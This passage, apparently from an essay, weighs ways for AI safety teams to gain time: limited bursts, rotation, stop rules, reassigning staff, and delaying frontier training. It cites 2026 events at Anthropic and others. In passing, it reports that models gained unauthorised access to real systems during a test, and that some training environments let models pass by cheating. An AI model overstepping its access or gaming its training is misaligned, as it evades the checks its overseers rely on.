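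Ending a burst only when the work is finished is dangerous, because safety work is rarely finished. An end date alone can also fail, because a manager can move it. The burst could end on a set date or when the team completes an agreed list of tasks, whichever comes first. An extension could require the consent of someone who doesn't benefit from the extra work.

Rotation is another way to limit the strain. Suppose a team divides into three groups, and each spends four weeks in a burst at 130% of its normal pace, four recovering at 80% and four at its normal pace. The team averages only about 3% more output than it would at a normal pace, but rotation lets it keep some people on an urgent task at all times while others are rested enough to check their work.

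Technology companies already do this for breakdowns. Google advises the engineers who keep its services running to have at least eight people in a rota at a single site, so that two can be on call each week and each person is on call one week in four. It considers more than two incidents in a shift too many, because dealing with one properly includes finding the cause and writing it up. A safety organisation with three people who can investigate an incident couldn't staff such a rota.

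Evidence from hospitals suggests that rotation works only with enough staff. In a 2004 trial in intensive care units, junior doctors made about a third more serious errors on a schedule with shifts of 24 hours or longer than on one without them. But in a larger trial in children's intensive care units, published in 2020, doctors made more errors when hospitals capped their shifts at 16 hours. The capped schedules had also given each doctor more patients, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for this. If a team shortens shifts without adding people, its reviewers may be less tired but more rushed.

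People kept in reserve can supply some of the missing staff. One commenter on Tyre's post proposed a network of people who do other work for now but would switch to alignment once someone declared crunch time. Volunteers who need a month to get access and learn the tools can't help in a three-week emergency, so an organisation would have to give them accounts and some practice beforehand, perhaps by including them in its drills.

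The hardest limit to design is a stop rule, because tired people judge their own decline badly. A team that reviews AI agents' work could plant known errors in it and count how many its reviewers find. In the earlier example, a reviewer catches 80% of errors when rested and 60% when tired. If the team plants ten errors in a week and stops the burst when she finds six or fewer, it will stop 62% of the time if she is tired and 12% of the time if she is rested. With 40 planted errors and a threshold of 28, those rates become 93% and 9%. This method takes effort to set up and works only for jobs where someone already knows the right answer.

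Nobody can plant errors in this way in research that depends on ideas. Instead, a rested colleague from another team could read the plan every week, with the authority to halt the burst. Kranz's account of Apollo suggests that people inside a rushed team may see the problems and still say nothing.

### Moving people to urgent work

An organisation with enough staff can often avoid a burst by moving people to the urgent work. In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team decided that the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also moved from training models to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped work on most new features.

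500 people would have to raise their output by 30% through overtime to match the work of 150 additional people. Even if the newcomers were only half as productive as specialists, matching them would take 250 people raising their output by 30%. Anthropic also gave each team strict criteria to meet before its members could return to their old jobs, and says that most teams had met them by early summer. It doesn't say how many hours anyone worked, so some of these people may also have worked in a burst.

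Training the newcomers also takes time. Suppose an engineer produces nothing in her first month and takes up a quarter of a specialist's time, then works at 70% of the specialist's rate. She makes up for that time about six weeks after she starts. If the specialist could instead get 30% more done by working overtime, moving the engineer is better only when the work lasts more than about ten weeks. So an organisation should move people early and keep overtime for deadlines too close for anyone new to help.

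Reassignment works best when there is a list of tasks to do. Anthropic's teams could block outbound traffic from computing clusters, retire old systems and cut the number of accounts with access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A product engineer may be nearly as good at these tasks as a security engineer, but is less likely to know what to try next on an open alignment problem.

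Even a large effort can miss an important danger. Anthropic found in July that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests in an outside company's environment, where someone had mistakenly left internet access open. Anthropic admits that the spring's work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. Working longer hours on the same list would not have covered them.

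By spring, the company's staff were producing reinforcement learning environments, the tasks on which a model trains, faster than reviewers could check them. In April, it also froze all changes to the environments used in its main training for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of these environments for faults, such as letting a model pass by cheating, and reinstated those only after repair.

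Suppose 120 environments arrive each week and reviewers can check 100. The reviewers could keep up by working 20% faster, but they would have to sustain that pace for as long as environments kept arriving at that rate. A four-week freeze on new environments would let them clear a backlog of 400, which takes 20 weeks to build up, at their normal pace. A freeze doesn't ensure careful review, though. Anthropic still had trouble after its freeze because human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

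Anthropic went further in November, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (the running of trained models), to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders.

This can help in two ways, because the same people stop speeding up AI and start making it safer. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) stressed that these moves were costly, so the announcement was more than a delay. But moving people probably slows AI progress only slightly. Using the rough relationship between productivity and progress at Anthropic calculated earlier, losing a tenth of the research effort would slow progress by only about 3%.

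Few safety organisations can copy this. A company with thousands of employees can stop building features for a few months, but a nonprofit with 20 researchers has nobody to reassign. Reassigned employees also still report to the company, so they can't replace outside testers whose value depends partly on their independence.

### Gaining time by slowing AI

Delaying a deadline gives everyone in the field more time. If it moves back by six weeks, 1,000 safety researchers gain about 115 person-years of work. Overtime that raised their output by 30% would take 20 weeks to add as much, and they would then have to recover.

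On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* puts the number of signatories at 1,224. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately setting the pace of automated AI development. Society may need "the option to buy time", in the words quoted by Reece (2026). The signatories aren't asking anyone to slow down yet, and Mowshowitz describes the letter as a request to prepare mechanisms for future coordination.

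Like a drill, the letter is about preparing before an emergency. Governments that haven't worked out how to verify a slowdown by then will have to use the emergency itself to do so. The signatories thought this preparation had hardly begun, and Fortune (2026) quotes their statement that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" for setting a common pace.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive made the case for using such tools in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. He compares studying the alignment of models that weak to learning human psychology from bacteria. Today's models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn a great deal from them. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce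 the risk if researchers used it to advance alignment.

His argument, like the case for a burst, depends on people knowing how to use the time. But mistakes do less harm during a delay. If a team spends the first month of a six-month delay on the wrong idea, it still has five months and its health, whereas after a month of a burst it would already be tired.

Amodei proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with access like an employee's, and that democratic countries, and later the whole world, coordinate on the pace of AI development. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the biggest labs backed him within nine hours. President Trump objected. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, writes that China's *Global Times* also objected, calling the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

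So far, companies have delayed their work separately. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September because of safety concerns raised by its own researchers. This is some evidence that staff can get a delay by objecting. Anthropic's pauses in the summer and OpenAI's in the autumn followed incidents. Anthropic stopped some cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, its riskier reinforcement learning.

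On 30 November Amodei announced Anthropic's latest delay, which did not follow an incident. The company had put off pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. This is a stop rule set in advance, though Anthropic itself will judge whether it has met the standard.

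Competition limits how much time one company can gain by delaying a model. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports growing agreement among AI developers that they may soon need to slow down, and that no company can do it alone. If a rival is four weeks behind, a six-week delay puts off the first model of that kind by only four weeks. The company's researchers still get six more weeks to work on its own model, but researchers concerned with the most dangerous model anywhere get only four.

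The company may lose less than its leaders fear. Anthropic's shares rose almost 16% on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after they began trading. One day's price is weak evidence of why investors bought, and they might react differently to a year's delay. Researchers can also keep improving training methods while pretraining is paused, so the company may make up part of the lost time with its next model.

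In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He now proposes laws that would set speed limits on recursive self-improvement and require audits and testing.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports most of these proposals but doubts they will bind anyone. He thinks a company could write its risk report to satisfy the law while missing its purpose, and that the labs have not given embedded evaluators the full access they promised. He also finds no explanation of why Amodei believes Anthropic can build AI safely, or would notice in time if it couldn't. If evaluators can't see enough to tell whether a company has slowed down, its rivals have little reason to do the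 same.

A company also has to decide when to use up its lead. *Slowing AI* asks how buying time now trades off against buying it later. A company three months ahead of its rivals uses up almost half its lead with a six-week delay, and may then be unable to pause when it has a more dangerous model to study. Anthropic's delay makes more sense if the security it builds in those weeks will protect every later model, which is one of the reasons Amodei gives for it.

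A delay replaces a burst only if managers don't fill it with new work. Anthropic's staff now have a target date in January, a higher standard to meet and more than 100 new colleagues to train. They can work normal hours if the company keeps its promise to extend the delay when the work isn't ready, but they will have a six-week crunch if everyone understands that January is fixed.
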